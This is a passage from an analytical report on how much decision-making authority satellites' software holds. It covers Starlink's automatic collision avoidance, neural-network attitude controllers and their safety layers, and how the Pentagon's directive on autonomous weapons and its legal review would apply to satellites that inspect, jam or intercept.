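Here ω is the rate of turn, dω/dt is how fast that rate is rising, and α sets how strictly the layer limits that rise. With the 20-degree limit and α at 0.1 per second, a satellite turning at 10 degrees per second may speed up by up to 1 degree per second each second. At 19 degrees per second the most it may speed up is 0.1, and at 20 it may not speed up at all. The controller keeps working, and the layer intervenes only near the limit.

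AFRL's flight carried both kinds of protection, but only in "shadow mode", logging what they would have done without taking control. A watchdog looked for situations outside those that engineers had verified, in which it would have handed control to a backup system. Guardrails checked the satellite's condition and the network's output, and would have stepped in near a set boundary. Würzburg's network, by contrast, flew with a working safety layer. The ordinary fault protection on AFRL's satellite was presumably still on, though AFRL does not mention it.

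Shadow mode is a sensible way to begin because a faulty safety layer could interrupt a controller that is working well. The log should show how often the safety layers would have intervened and whether those interventions would have been correct. AFRL's announcement omits those figures, which would be more useful to a commander than knowing that the satellite reached its target.

Rule-based software can also need overruling. In a simulation that Whitney and Melville cite, a rule-based scheduler for an imaging satellite had a safety layer activation rate of 6.85 per cent. A scheduler trained by reinforcement learning never triggered the layer and photographed 34.09 targets, slightly more than the rule-based scheduler's 33.77.

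A safety layer also depends on good measurements. In 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft was supposed to approach an old military communications satellite and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. Errors in its estimates of its own position and speed made DART use far too much propellant, and it bumped into the other satellite. NASA's investigators found that the collision-avoidance software had relied on the same faulty estimates as the rest of the system. DART could not receive commands, so no one on the ground could intervene.

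Setting the limits is a use of authority. InnoCube's team tightened its limits shortly before the first test and later relaxed them, doubling the wheels' maximum acceleration from 50 to 100 revolutions per minute per second. This was a technical adjustment on a university satellite, but a similar edit on a military satellite could change how close it may come to another country's spacecraft, so the commander should decide who may make it. Some limits cannot go into a safety layer, such as a ban on manoeuvres that another government would take as a threat.

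### Letting software choose what to photograph

Chinese scientists have also handed control of a satellite to AI, according to a headline from Mediasat, a Ukrainian satellite and television news site. In the best-known Chinese trial, in 2023, researchers at Wuhan University let AI direct Qimingxing-1, a small Earth observation satellite, for 24 hours, according to press accounts. The AI chose places to photograph, including Patna in India and Osaka in Japan. The accounts contain no explanation for these choices.

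If these accounts are right, Qimingxing-1's software made a more important decision than the networks that pointed InnoCube and AFRL's satellite, because it also chose what to observe. People told those networks where to point. Choosing targets is a mission task, and doing it without approval is level 4. The evidence is much weaker than for InnoCube, whose team published its method and flight data. The press accounts do not establish whether the researchers had limited the AI to a list of permitted targets, which would have given it considerably less freedom.

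If a satellite chooses wrongly in such a trial, its owner loses a few hours of photographs. In wartime, an opponent could infer from a pattern of odd choices what the owner was interested in.

### How a large constellation avoids collisions

Avoiding collisions is the most common decision that satellites make without approval. SpaceX's Starlink network, which provides internet access from more than 10,000 satellites in low orbit, is by far the largest user of automatic avoidance.

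#### From a warning to a burn

Collision avoidance starts with predictions of where each object will be. Operators can upload their satellites' planned paths and an estimate of the uncertainty. The US Space Force's 19th Space Defense Squadron then screens these paths, and those of the debris it tracks, for close approaches. Screening runs every eight hours, according to a report by SpaceX (2026) to the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator of satellite communications. When two objects are predicted to pass close to each other, the squadron issues a warning called a conjunction data message. It generated about 600,000 of these a day in 2023, according to *Collision avoidance*, a page from the German space agency, DLR.

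The next step is to turn a predicted miss into a probability. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction across the path and much larger than the objects, the probability of a collision is roughly

P ≈ (R²/2σ²) e^(−d²/2σ²)

Here R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted miss distance and σ is the uncertainty in d. Many operators plan a manoeuvre when P reaches 1 in 10,000. Starlink satellites move when P exceeds 3 in 10 million, and SpaceX also applies criteria based on miss distance alone.

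If R is 10 metres and σ is 200 metres, a satellite using the usual threshold would move if the predicted miss were under about 450 metres, and one using SpaceX's would move if it were under about 820 metres. The difference is greater when the data is poor. If σ is 1 km, P cannot rise above 1 in 20,000 even for a predicted direct hit, so a satellite using the usual threshold would never move. A Starlink satellite would move for any predicted miss under about 3.2 km.

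The burn can be tiny if the satellite makes it early enough. At 550 km, a change of 1 centimetre per second along the direction of travel shifts a satellite by about 170 metres on each orbit, or 1.4 km after eight orbits. With only one orbit left, a shift of 1 km takes about 6 centimetres per second. Either burn uses far less propellant than a large geostationary satellite uses to hold its position for a year, so headquarters has little reason to keep this decision for the sake of saving fuel.

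#### How often it happens

Starlink satellites made 207,152 of these manoeuvres between 1 December 2025 and 31 May 2026, about 1,140 a day or one every 76 seconds. The older generation made 65,137 and the newer one 142,015. The average satellite moved 36 times a year in the older generation and 46 times in the newer one.

Starlink satellites made over 355,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the past year, more than three times the number in 2024, according to Pultarova (2026) in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. The constellation grew from about 6,000 satellites in the same period, and SpaceX had also lowered its threshold for moving, so the increase does not mean that orbit became three times as dangerous. In *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, de Selding pointed out that the lower threshold made the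 figures in an earlier filing hard to compare.

#### What people still do

SpaceX told the regulator that its satellites "can autonomously evaluate risk and plan avoidance maneuvers, without human input", according to a presentation quoted by the website Tesmanian. People remain in an oversight role "as an added measure of safety". In 2019, controllers double-checked the satellites' decisions, according to The Space Review. Quartz reported that year that SpaceX planned to have no human in the loop, while at other operators a flight team stepped in to plan each manoeuvre. People now probably supervise the satellites' decisions ("on the loop") rather than approve each one ("in the loop").

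The extent of this oversight is unclear, because SpaceX's count of manoeuvres does not show how many its staff reviewed, changed or cancelled. If a person spent ten minutes on each manoeuvre, the work would take about 190 hours a day, or two dozen people on eight-hour shifts. A company of SpaceX's size could afford that, so the number of manoeuvres does not by itself make human approval impossible. But people who approve harmless burns all day would soon do it without much thought.

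SpaceX's stronger argument is about speed. In late 2025, another operator's satellite manoeuvred about five hours before it was due to pass a Starlink satellite and cut the predicted miss distance to around 60 metres. SpaceX's tracking system detected the change, and within an hour the Starlink satellite had planned a burn to avoid a collision. Starlink claims that the avoidance might have failed if it had required human approval. That is possible, but about four hours remained, plenty of time for an alert person to approve one burn. The case is better evidence for fast tracking and warnings than for removing human approval.

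People also decide when the automatic system applies. In September 2019, the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid a Starlink satellite whose automatic avoidance was switched off. At the time, SpaceX used automatic avoidance only on satellites that had reached their operational orbits. SpaceX's *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* explains that the company also plans routes that keep its satellites well away from crewed space stations, and that its operations team monitors possible close approaches.

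#### Who gives way

If two satellites both move to avoid a collision, they can move into each other's new path, so operators need a rule about who moves. Starlink usually moves, and its satellites do so automatically, without first asking the other object's operator. States have a separate duty to consult one another about some activities in orbit. When another company's satellites cross Starlink's orbits, SpaceX often agrees to divide the responsibility by time. The other operator may move early on, and Starlink takes over closer to the encounter, so neither has to contact the other each time. Outside these agreements, other operators moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months.

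That works while one constellation is willing to do nearly all the moving, but it may not work between two large constellations that each expect to decide for themselves. NASA has worked with SpaceX on coordinating manoeuvres automatically, using its four Starling satellites. NASA's Howard Cannon told SpaceNews, "You can't have humans in the loop." Under the plan that SpaceNews described, software on the ground would warn of a collision, and the Starling satellites would plan manoeuvres and ask the ground systems for approval. The satellites could not act alone, but no person would have to approve the burn.

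#### Bad data and remaining risk

Automatic avoidance depends on accurate predictions of satellites' paths. SpaceX complains that some operators publish impossible paths for their satellites, understate the uncertainty or share nothing for long periods. It also says that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither planned paths nor contact details. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that air drag makes the calculated probabilities very inaccurate and that satellites are often "dodging ghosts". The worked example with an uncertainty of 1 km shows how that happens. With a low probability threshold, the satellite moves more often to make up for poor data.

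Even successful manoeuvres leave some risk of collision. Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that each one reduces the risk to about one in a million, and that Starlink could reach a million manoeuvres in total by June 2027. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision in N manoeuvres is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the risk left after each manoeuvre. Lewis's figures give 63 per cent. His one-in-a-million figure is probably too high for Starlink today, because its satellites now move whenever the risk exceeds 3 in 10 million. Using that value for p gives 26 per cent. Somebody has to track the cumulative risk, because each manoeuvre looks safe when reviewed on its own.

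A military operator also has to worry that an opponent could use the rule against it. SpaceX has published its threshold, so another operator can work out how close to fly, or what false path to publish, to make a Starlink satellite move. Starlink satellites moved 1,057 times in six months, or nearly six times a day, to avoid a single Chinese government satellite, Yaogan-36 04C. Nothing suggests that China intended this, and Starlink satellites moved even more often for several commercial satellites. Starlink loses little when a satellite moves, because others can cover for it, but a lone reconnaissance satellite might miss the photograph it was about to take.

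### Where the cases fall on the scale

Rating each function separately gives the following:

| Case | What the software decided | Kind of decision | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| InnoCube and AFRL's network | How to turn to a chosen orientation | Upkeep | 0, since only the method of control was new |
| LIME | Which of three actions it would take to keep the satellite alive | Upkeep | 2 at most, since it could not act |
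| Starling plan | How to avoid a collision, with approval from ground software | Upkeep | 2 for the satellite, 3 for the ground |
| Starlink | Whether and how to avoid a collision | Upkeep | 3 |
| Qimingxing-1 | What to photograph | Mission task | 4, if the press accounts are right |

AFRL's network would deserve a higher rating if it identified the hazardous conditions itself and chose how to respond. None of these cases involved the use of force.

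The scale measures a satellite's independence from the ground, regardless of how difficult or new its software is. Starlink's avoidance rule is simple, yet it gives satellites more authority to act than the widely reported neural networks do. That authority is easy to justify because the condition for acting is a number, the manoeuvre is small and usually harmless, and waiting makes the burn larger. Manoeuvring near a hostile satellite is harder to justify because the other side can react and the danger depends on what it intends.

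### What American military constellations automate

Much less is public about military satellites. Whitney and Melville write that most modern satellite missions, military or not, still rely mainly on scripted commands that need significant human oversight. Fault protection, such as safe mode, is an exception.

Much of the known automation is on the ground. The 19th Space Defense Squadron produces 600,000 collision warnings a day, too many to prepare by hand. Starlink's software uses these warnings, so thousands of commercial satellites act on a military unit's data without a person's approval. The squadron does not order the avoidance burns, but an error in its data could trigger many of them.

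GPS shows that a military constellation can have more autonomy than its operators normally use. Engineers designed one generation of GPS satellites, first launched in 1997, to measure the distances between themselves and update their own navigation data for up to 180 days without help from the ground. In normal operation, crews still send them new data regularly. This autonomy would be useful if an enemy destroyed the control stations, but it only covers correcting the signal the satellites already broadcast, not choosing which users to serve.

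The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, is building a large constellation in low orbit for communications and missile tracking. Under its published plans, the satellites pass data to one another by laser and process some of it on board. Software that routes messages or picks out a missile's track from infrared images supports a mission task, but it follows rules that people set and does not decide what to do about the missile.

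SpaceX also builds a version of its satellites, called Starshield, for the US government. These satellites could presumably use Starlink's avoidance system, but public information does not show whether they do, or whether a military operator has changed the threshold or required a person's approval. The owner of a reconnaissance satellite might well want such changes, because an automatic burn can spoil a planned photograph, and if SpaceX published the satellite's planned path, as it does for Starlink, an opponent would know when to hide.

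Simple functions can run with little computing power. InnoCube's network ran on a 40 MHz processor and made one decision a second, each taking about 38 milliseconds. AFRL plans more complex autonomous operations on later flights. It has not announced that any military constellation in service will use a neural network for control, or published how a commander would approve such a network.

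## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, applied to satellites

The US Department of Defense has had an approval procedure for autonomous weapons since 2012, and it covers weapons in orbit and on Earth. It does not cover a satellite that only points itself or avoids debris, because such a satellite is not a weapon. Whether it covers satellites that approach, jam or shoot at other objects depends on a few terms that the procedure does not define.

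### The current edition and the order to rewrite it

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The latest known edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, but experts told Breaking Defense that the revision mostly clarified the old policy.

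A new edition of the directive is overdue. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that required the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The deadline was 3 September, and no later edition had come to light by early December. The update is meant partly to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid update could shorten testing or reduce the judgement that commanders and operators exercise.

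Other Pentagon policy has moved towards faster adoption of AI. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In April the military revised its doctrine on choosing targets, which now anticipates a shift from a person starting each action to AI starting it while a person monitors. The doctrine also says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine covers future wars, but the official's assurance may not remain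 true.

Hegseth is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin work by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes its mission as building and sustaining affordable uncrewed systems in large numbers. The report mentions no change to how the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

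The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition covers weapons with a human out of the loop and weapons with a human on the loop, who watches and can stop the weapon. The Pentagon calls the second kind "operator-supervised" if its operators can end an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

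A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, decide when to fire, and steer the weapon. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a type of aircraft does not. In orbit, a weapon would be semi-autonomous if its operator selected three particular satellites and the software timed the attack, but autonomous if the operator told it to attack any satellite of a certain model.

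Designers must build both types of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon does not define "appropriate", but it does require a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.

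Under the directive, a weapon in orbit that could no longer stay within its limits and could not reach an operator would have to stop, unlike the ground vehicle in Hepworth and colleagues' story, which took its detour without an answer.

### Two approvals before a weapon enters service

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Three must approve it again before the armed forces use it in operations. They have to verify the following:

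| | Before formal development | Before operational use |
|---|---|---|
| **Who approves** | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| **Human judgement** | The design allows appropriate judgement and keeps attacks within the intended time and area | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
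| **Operator control** | The weapon ends an attack or asks an operator if it cannot stay within its limits | Trained operators can understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch functions on and off |
| **Testing** | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| **Risk** | The design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use |
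| **Law** | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The second approval could come long after a satellite's launch. The Pentagon does not count tests, exercises or experiments as operational use. The Space Force could therefore in principle fly an armed satellite as an experiment for a year before needing the approval, then make it an operational weapon, possibly without changing its hardware.

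A later software update requires both approvals again if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Operators can make such a change to a satellite by radio. The Pentagon does not define how large a change must be, so somebody has to judge each update.

Two of the directive's tests are harder to pass in orbit. Engineers may work out within an hour how to correct a fault, but they have to wait for the next contact with the satellite to send the correction. Realistic testing is also difficult, because destroying a satellite scatters debris and a test near another country's spacecraft could alarm its owner. Reviewers would probably have to rely heavily on simulation, which can be inaccurate. When a neural network ran on the InnoCube satellite, the reaction wheels behaved differently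 from the simulated ones.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The general requirement for human judgement and the armed services' separate duty to conduct a legal review still apply.

It is hard to tell how the procedure works in practice, because there is no public record of how reviewers have interpreted the directive for any weapon, let alone a satellite. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report to Congress that found no weapon known to have gone through senior review. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

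### What falls outside the directive and what skips the senior review

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines or any system that is not a weapon system. A satellite in any of these categories does not have to meet the directive's standards for testing or human judgement.

Four groups of weapons do have to meet those standards but can skip the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
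2. Operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend installations or platforms with people in them. The attack must leave little time to respond or threaten to overwhelm the defences.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels during operations.
4. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, in accordance with a separate directive on non-lethal weapons.

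Officials are supposed to document why one of these exemptions applies, before formal development and again before operational use.

The third exemption is broader than the second in one respect, because the attack on an uncrewed vehicle doesn't have to be sudden or overwhelming. Read literally, it could cover a weapon that fires at a slow-moving object hours before any collision, when there would be time to ask a senior official. But an operator has to be able to intervene, so the software would have to keep the weapon from firing whenever the satellite was out of contact.

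The fourth exemption does not require supervision, so a weapon that qualifies could choose its targets and act while completely out of contact, even if none of the senior officials had reviewed the weapon.

#### Is a satellite a "vehicle"?

The third exemption could cover a weapon that defends a satellite, but only if a satellite counts as a vehicle, a word the Pentagon does not define in the directive. Satellites are uncrewed, and engineers often call them "space vehicles".

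The rest of the text supports the opposite reading. The Pentagon uses "platform" when it wants a term that includes spacecraft, as in its definition of a remotely operated platform, which lists air, land, sea and space. It also uses "platforms" in the exemption for defending crewed systems, but "vehicles and/or vessels" for uncrewed ones. This suggests that the drafters were thinking of drones, ground robots and boats, although they may not have considered satellites at all.

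Either reading could be right, but the narrower one is safer. Destroying a spacecraft that turned out to support another country's missile warning might lead to nuclear war, whereas shooting down a drone to protect an uncrewed boat is unlikely to. An armed service that is unsure can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the directive's 2023 edition created to support the senior reviewers and advise on which weapons need review.

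### How the directive would treat five satellites

The table assumes that each satellite's software acts without approval from a person.

| What the satellite does | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses what to photograph | No | No | Its software selects targets for a weapon |
| Dodges debris | No | No | It carries a weapon |
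| Inspects a foreign satellite | Probably not | No | Its owner intends it to ram, grab or disable the other satellite |
| Jams a foreign satellite | Probably | Probably not | Jamming does not count as force, or does not qualify as non-lethal |
| Fires an interceptor | Yes | Yes, if software selects the target and no exemption applies | An operator selects each target, or the interceptor qualifies as a local defence |

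The photography satellite is an easy case as long as people decide what to do with the pictures. The case is harder if its software identifies a missile launcher and sends the coordinates to a missile, which attacks without an operator choosing the launcher. The satellite and the missile would then select and attack the target together, so it would make little sense to assess only the missile. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software connecting sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. That would settle whether the directive covers such a satellite, but it could also bring many data-processing satellites under the directive.

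The satellite that dodges debris would come under the directive only if it were armed, and even then avoiding debris would not make it an autonomous weapon. If it attacked only targets that an operator had selected, it would be semi-autonomous and would not need senior review.

#### The inspection satellite

An inspection satellite with cameras and no weapon is probably an unarmed platform. The difficulty is that any satellite that can manoeuvre can also collide. Its kinetic energy is

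E = ½mv²

Here m is its mass and v is its speed relative to the other object. A 500 kg satellite that hit another at 10 km per second, a realistic speed where low orbits cross, would release 25 billion joules, about as much as six tonnes of TNT. An inspector approaches far more slowly, but even a gentle collision can break a solar panel or an antenna.

If the capacity to do damage were enough to make a satellite a weapon, every satellite would be one, and the category would be useless. The owner's purpose is a better test. A satellite that the Space Force had designed to ram others would be a weapon even if it carried no explosives. However, an opponent can see only what an inspection satellite does and might assume it is a weapon.

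The directive therefore does not cover a serious risk. Software could bring an unarmed inspection satellite so close to a missile-warning satellite that the warning satellite's owner feared an attack, and the directive would not apply, because nobody had used force. American doctrine includes movement and manoeuvre in orbital warfare, but that does not make every manoeuvre a use of force. Other orders would have to set a minimum distance between satellites.

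#### The jammer

A Space Force satellite built to jam other satellites would probably be a weapon system. The directive does not define "force", but it covers non-kinetic as well as kinetic force, which suggests that the Pentagon can count electronic interference. If software chose which satellite to jam, the weapon would be autonomous. The fourth exemption might then excuse it from the senior review.

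Whether jamming qualifies depends partly on the Pentagon's separate directive on non-lethal weapons. The Pentagon generally calls weapons non-lethal if they are designed to incapacitate people or equipment while limiting deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. A jammer designed only to cut an army's communications may not fit this definition, even if it injures nobody directly.

The exemption also seems to be based on what the weapon does to its target, regardless of who depends on that target. Jamming does no physical damage to a missile-warning satellite, but it could make a nuclear power expect a first strike. If the exemption applies to such a jammer, the Pentagon could field it without any of the senior officials considering that danger under this procedure. They might still consider it elsewhere, because approving a weapon does not authorize a commander to use it. The rules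 of engagement would still apply, as would the decisions reserved for the president or Space Command.

Disabling the same satellite with false commands could fall outside the directive, because the Pentagon might classify the software that sent them as a cyber capability. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop in 2023 that other policies already govern cyber systems. But a satellite that autonomously selected which spacecraft to take over would raise much the same questions as one that selected which to jam.

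#### The interceptor

An interceptor is a weapon on any reading, so its classification depends mainly on who selects the target. If an operator selects the missiles in a particular salvo, the interceptor looks semi-autonomous, even if its software decides when to fire. If the operator switches on a constellation and lets it attack any ballistic missile launched from a certain region in the next hour, software selects the targets and the weapon is autonomous.

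It could then avoid senior review only under one of the exemptions for defence, most likely the second. That exemption covers defences located away from the installation they protect, so it could perhaps include an interceptor in orbit that defends a base on the ground. But the exemption is for "local defense", and a shield over a whole country would be hard to describe as local. An operator would also have to be able to halt the weapon's attack in time, which is doubtful when there may be only seconds to decide.

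### The argument over "appropriate" judgement

The Pentagon deliberately sets no fixed level of human involvement. In a 2018 paper for the international talks on autonomous weapons, the US government argued that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Horowitz said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but sets requirements, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

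This flexibility is useful for satellites. A rule that a person must approve every action would stop a defensive system from working whenever its satellite was out of contact. It could also lead people to approve actions without thinking. Under the directive, people can exercise judgement earlier, when they set the system's limits, test the software and decide where to use it. Devitt's advance control directive would give reviewers evidence of those choices.

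Like the United States, Britain and NATO use flexible phrases. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

Critics mainly object that a flexible standard may permit almost anything. The 2012 edition did not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", yet officials could cite it for years as evidence that the United States was not building "killer robots", according to the Arms Control Association. Human Rights Watch called the revised directive an "inadequate response" to the legal, ethical and security risks. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which worked with Human Rights Watch on its review, warned that the directive could make it easier to develop autonomous weapons.

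The critics are right that the directive sets no minimum. Three officials could conclude that a weapon in orbit needs no contact with an operator for three days, and the text would not clearly rule this out. They would have to verify that its attacks stayed within the intended limits of time and area, but the commander could intend those limits to be very wide.

Much therefore depends on the people who apply the standard, and recent evidence about them is not reassuring. In 2026 the GAO surveyed ten officials who were developing AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps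 teach staff about those principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Some projects were at an early stage, and the ten officials were a small sample from more than 300 projects. But the directive requires autonomous weapons to follow those principles, and senior reviewers must confirm that somebody will monitor each weapon they approve.

The Pentagon could set a few minimum requirements for space and still keep most of the directive's flexibility. For example, it could require a person to select the target whenever a weapon would destroy a satellite or interfere with one that supports nuclear forces. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them, and such requirements would be compatible with that approach.

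### Legal review of a new weapon

Weapons that do not go through the senior review still need a legal review. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States has not ratified that treaty, but Pentagon policy requires lawyers to review the acquisition or modification of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon against all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

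The review starts only if someone decides that the system is a weapon. A satellite with a robotic arm could refuel a friendly spacecraft or break the antenna off a hostile one. If the Space Force bought it for refuelling, lawyers might never assess its use as a weapon. They would probably need to if a commander later planned to use the arm in combat, even though nobody had changed the satellite.

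For most weapons, lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can aim it at a military target. The commander then weighs the expected civilian harm before each attack. If software chooses the target, reviewers also have to examine how it would handle part of that judgement. The harm from jamming is hard to judge because one communications satellite may serve an army and a hospital on the same day, and the jammer's sensors may not reveal who is using the satellite. If an interceptor destroys a satellite, the harm could include debris damaging other countries' spacecraft years later.

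Software updates also complicate legal review. Lawyers may have reviewed a neural network by studying its behaviour in simulation, and retraining can change that behaviour. A new legal review after every small update would be slow, but the original conclusion is reliable only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one. A sensible compromise would be to repeat a fixed set of tests after each update and send the software back to the lawyers if its choice of targets changed.

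Hegseth has pressed for faster legal reviews of weapons that defend against drones. A memo he signed in September 2026 says that lawyers should finish within ten days of receiving the required information, and that systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a corrected version in November. The memo does not apply to satellites. If the Pentagon adopted a similar deadline for them, the result would depend mainly on what information lawyers had to receive before the ten days began, because testing a weapon in orbit and predicting who would suffer from its effects could take far longer than that.

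## A satellite that defends itself: a 2026 proposal to write down its authority

The Pentagon has not published rules for what a satellite's software may do when another spacecraft comes too close. Its directive on autonomous weapons does not cover an unarmed satellite that moves away, and it exempts some defensive weapons from senior review. In *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* (The Space Review, June 2026), Burak Oktenli proposed filling this gap with an "authority architecture", a set of rules that state what a machine may decide in a given situation, the legal basis for the decision and who answers for it.

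### The scenario and the three steps

Oktenli imagines an American early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit. Its sensors detect an object in a similar orbit that is closing fast, and the satellite has "mere seconds" to move or use a countermeasure. A person on the ground could not see the threat, work out the geometry, get approval and send the command in time, so software would have to decide on a manoeuvre that could start an international crisis.

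He complains that the Space Force's 2025 basic doctrine defines orbital warfare but leaves out the authority of autonomous systems. He wants the service to take three steps:

1. **Thresholds in doctrine.** The Space Force would define the points at which a system may decide for itself, and who is responsible if it decides wrongly.
2. **Limits in the design.** Space Futures Command, which is working out what the future force should look like, would require hardware locks and other constraints from the start.
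3. **A record of decisions.** When nobody can approve an action, the satellite would record what it decided. Commanders would audit the record once communications returned.

The complaint is largely correct, since none of the Space Force's four recent documents on command assigns authority to onboard software. But Oktenli does not mention that the 2024 mission command doctrine already lets a commander give permission in advance, through conditional authorities. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate" human judgement and allows weapons that select their own targets, although Oktenli writes that keeping a human in the loop remains the preferred doctrine for weapons on land, at sea and in the air.

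The Space Review names Oktenli as the author without giving an affiliation. He ends by crediting the "AUTHREX Space Vehicle framework" but does not explain what it is, who owns it or whether he has a stake in it, so readers cannot judge the framework from his article. If he helped to create it, he might benefit from a Space Force requirement for such a framework, though that would not make his argument wrong.

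### How much time there is to ask a person

Nearly all the time in an emergency is spent detecting the object, working out what it is doing and getting approval. Oktenli instead blames the "massive" signal delay between the satellite and the ground, but a command to a geostationary satellite and its acknowledgement take only about a quarter of a second, or 2.5 per cent of a ten-second emergency.

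The time available for those steps is roughly

time left to decide = d/v − t_move

Here d is the distance to the object, v is its closing speed and t_move is the time the satellite needs to get out of the way. Satellites are slow to dodge. Starting from rest relative to its planned position, a satellite of mass m with thrust F moves a distance s in time t:

s = ½(F/m)t²

A 2,000 kg satellite with 20 newtons of thrust needs about seven and a half minutes to move 1 km, not counting any time to turn and point its thrusters. The following table assumes somebody detects the object when it is 100 km away and the radio link works.

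| Closing speed | Time until it arrives | Time left to decide | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre per second | 28 hours | More than 27 hours | Headquarters, after contacting the object's owner |
| 10 metres per second | 2.8 hours | 2 hours 39 minutes | Headquarters, if the right people are available |
| 100 metres per second | 17 minutes | 9 minutes | The crew, if it already has conditional authority |
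| 200 metres per second | 8 minutes | Less than 1 minute | Only the satellite |
| 1,500 metres per second | 67 seconds | None | Nobody could move the satellite 1 km in time |

These illustrations are simplified to a straight approach at constant speed. Over 2.8 hours, orbital motion would carry a coasting object tens of kilometres off a straight path, so a real attacker would have to plan for the curve or keep correcting its course. If it can correct its course, it can also follow a satellite that dodges.

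The slower rows are more typical of two spacecraft in similar geostationary orbits. A satellite drifting along the orbit at one degree a day passes its neighbours at about 8.5 metres per second. To close at 100 metres per second, it would have to burn about as much propellant as it uses to hold its position for two years, and trackers have a good chance of noticing such a large burn. An object closing at 1,500 metres per second would usually be on a very different orbit, such as the long ellipse that rockets use to deliver satellites to geostationary height.

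In Oktenli's scenario, handing the decision to software would not help the satellite dodge, because it would move only half a metre in ten seconds. Software could still close a shutter or switch on a jammer in that time. An emergency lasting seconds is most likely when the other spacecraft is already very close. An object 1 km away, closing at 100 metres per second, arrives in ten seconds. A commander who has let a foreign spacecraft sit 1 km away has already made the important decision, so the first threshold for consulting a person should be much farther out.

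People can use the time only if they know about the approach. In September 2025 General Saltzman told a space surveillance conference in Hawaii that the Space Force could not be satisfied with taking hours to detect activity in orbit, or weeks or months to fully explain an event. If detection takes two hours, an approach at 10 metres per second leaves about 39 minutes for everything else. Faster detection would give people more time and leave fewer cases in which software must act alone.

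#### When contact is lost

Oktenli's argument is stronger for jamming and cyberattacks, which can cut the link altogether. A satellite that cannot reach its crew may have to respond by itself even to an object closing at 1 metre per second.

The software could keep trying to restore contact until the last moment at which moving would still work, but a later move takes more propellant. With 2.8 hours to spare, the example satellite can shift its position by 1 km with a speed change of about 0.1 metres per second, which uses less than 0.1 kg of propellant if the exhaust leaves at 3 km per second. If it waits until the last seven and a half minutes, it needs about 4.5 metres per second and 3 kg, roughly what it uses in a month to hold its position. A commander could reasonably permit a small early move while contact is lost, and larger ones only if the object keeps approaching.

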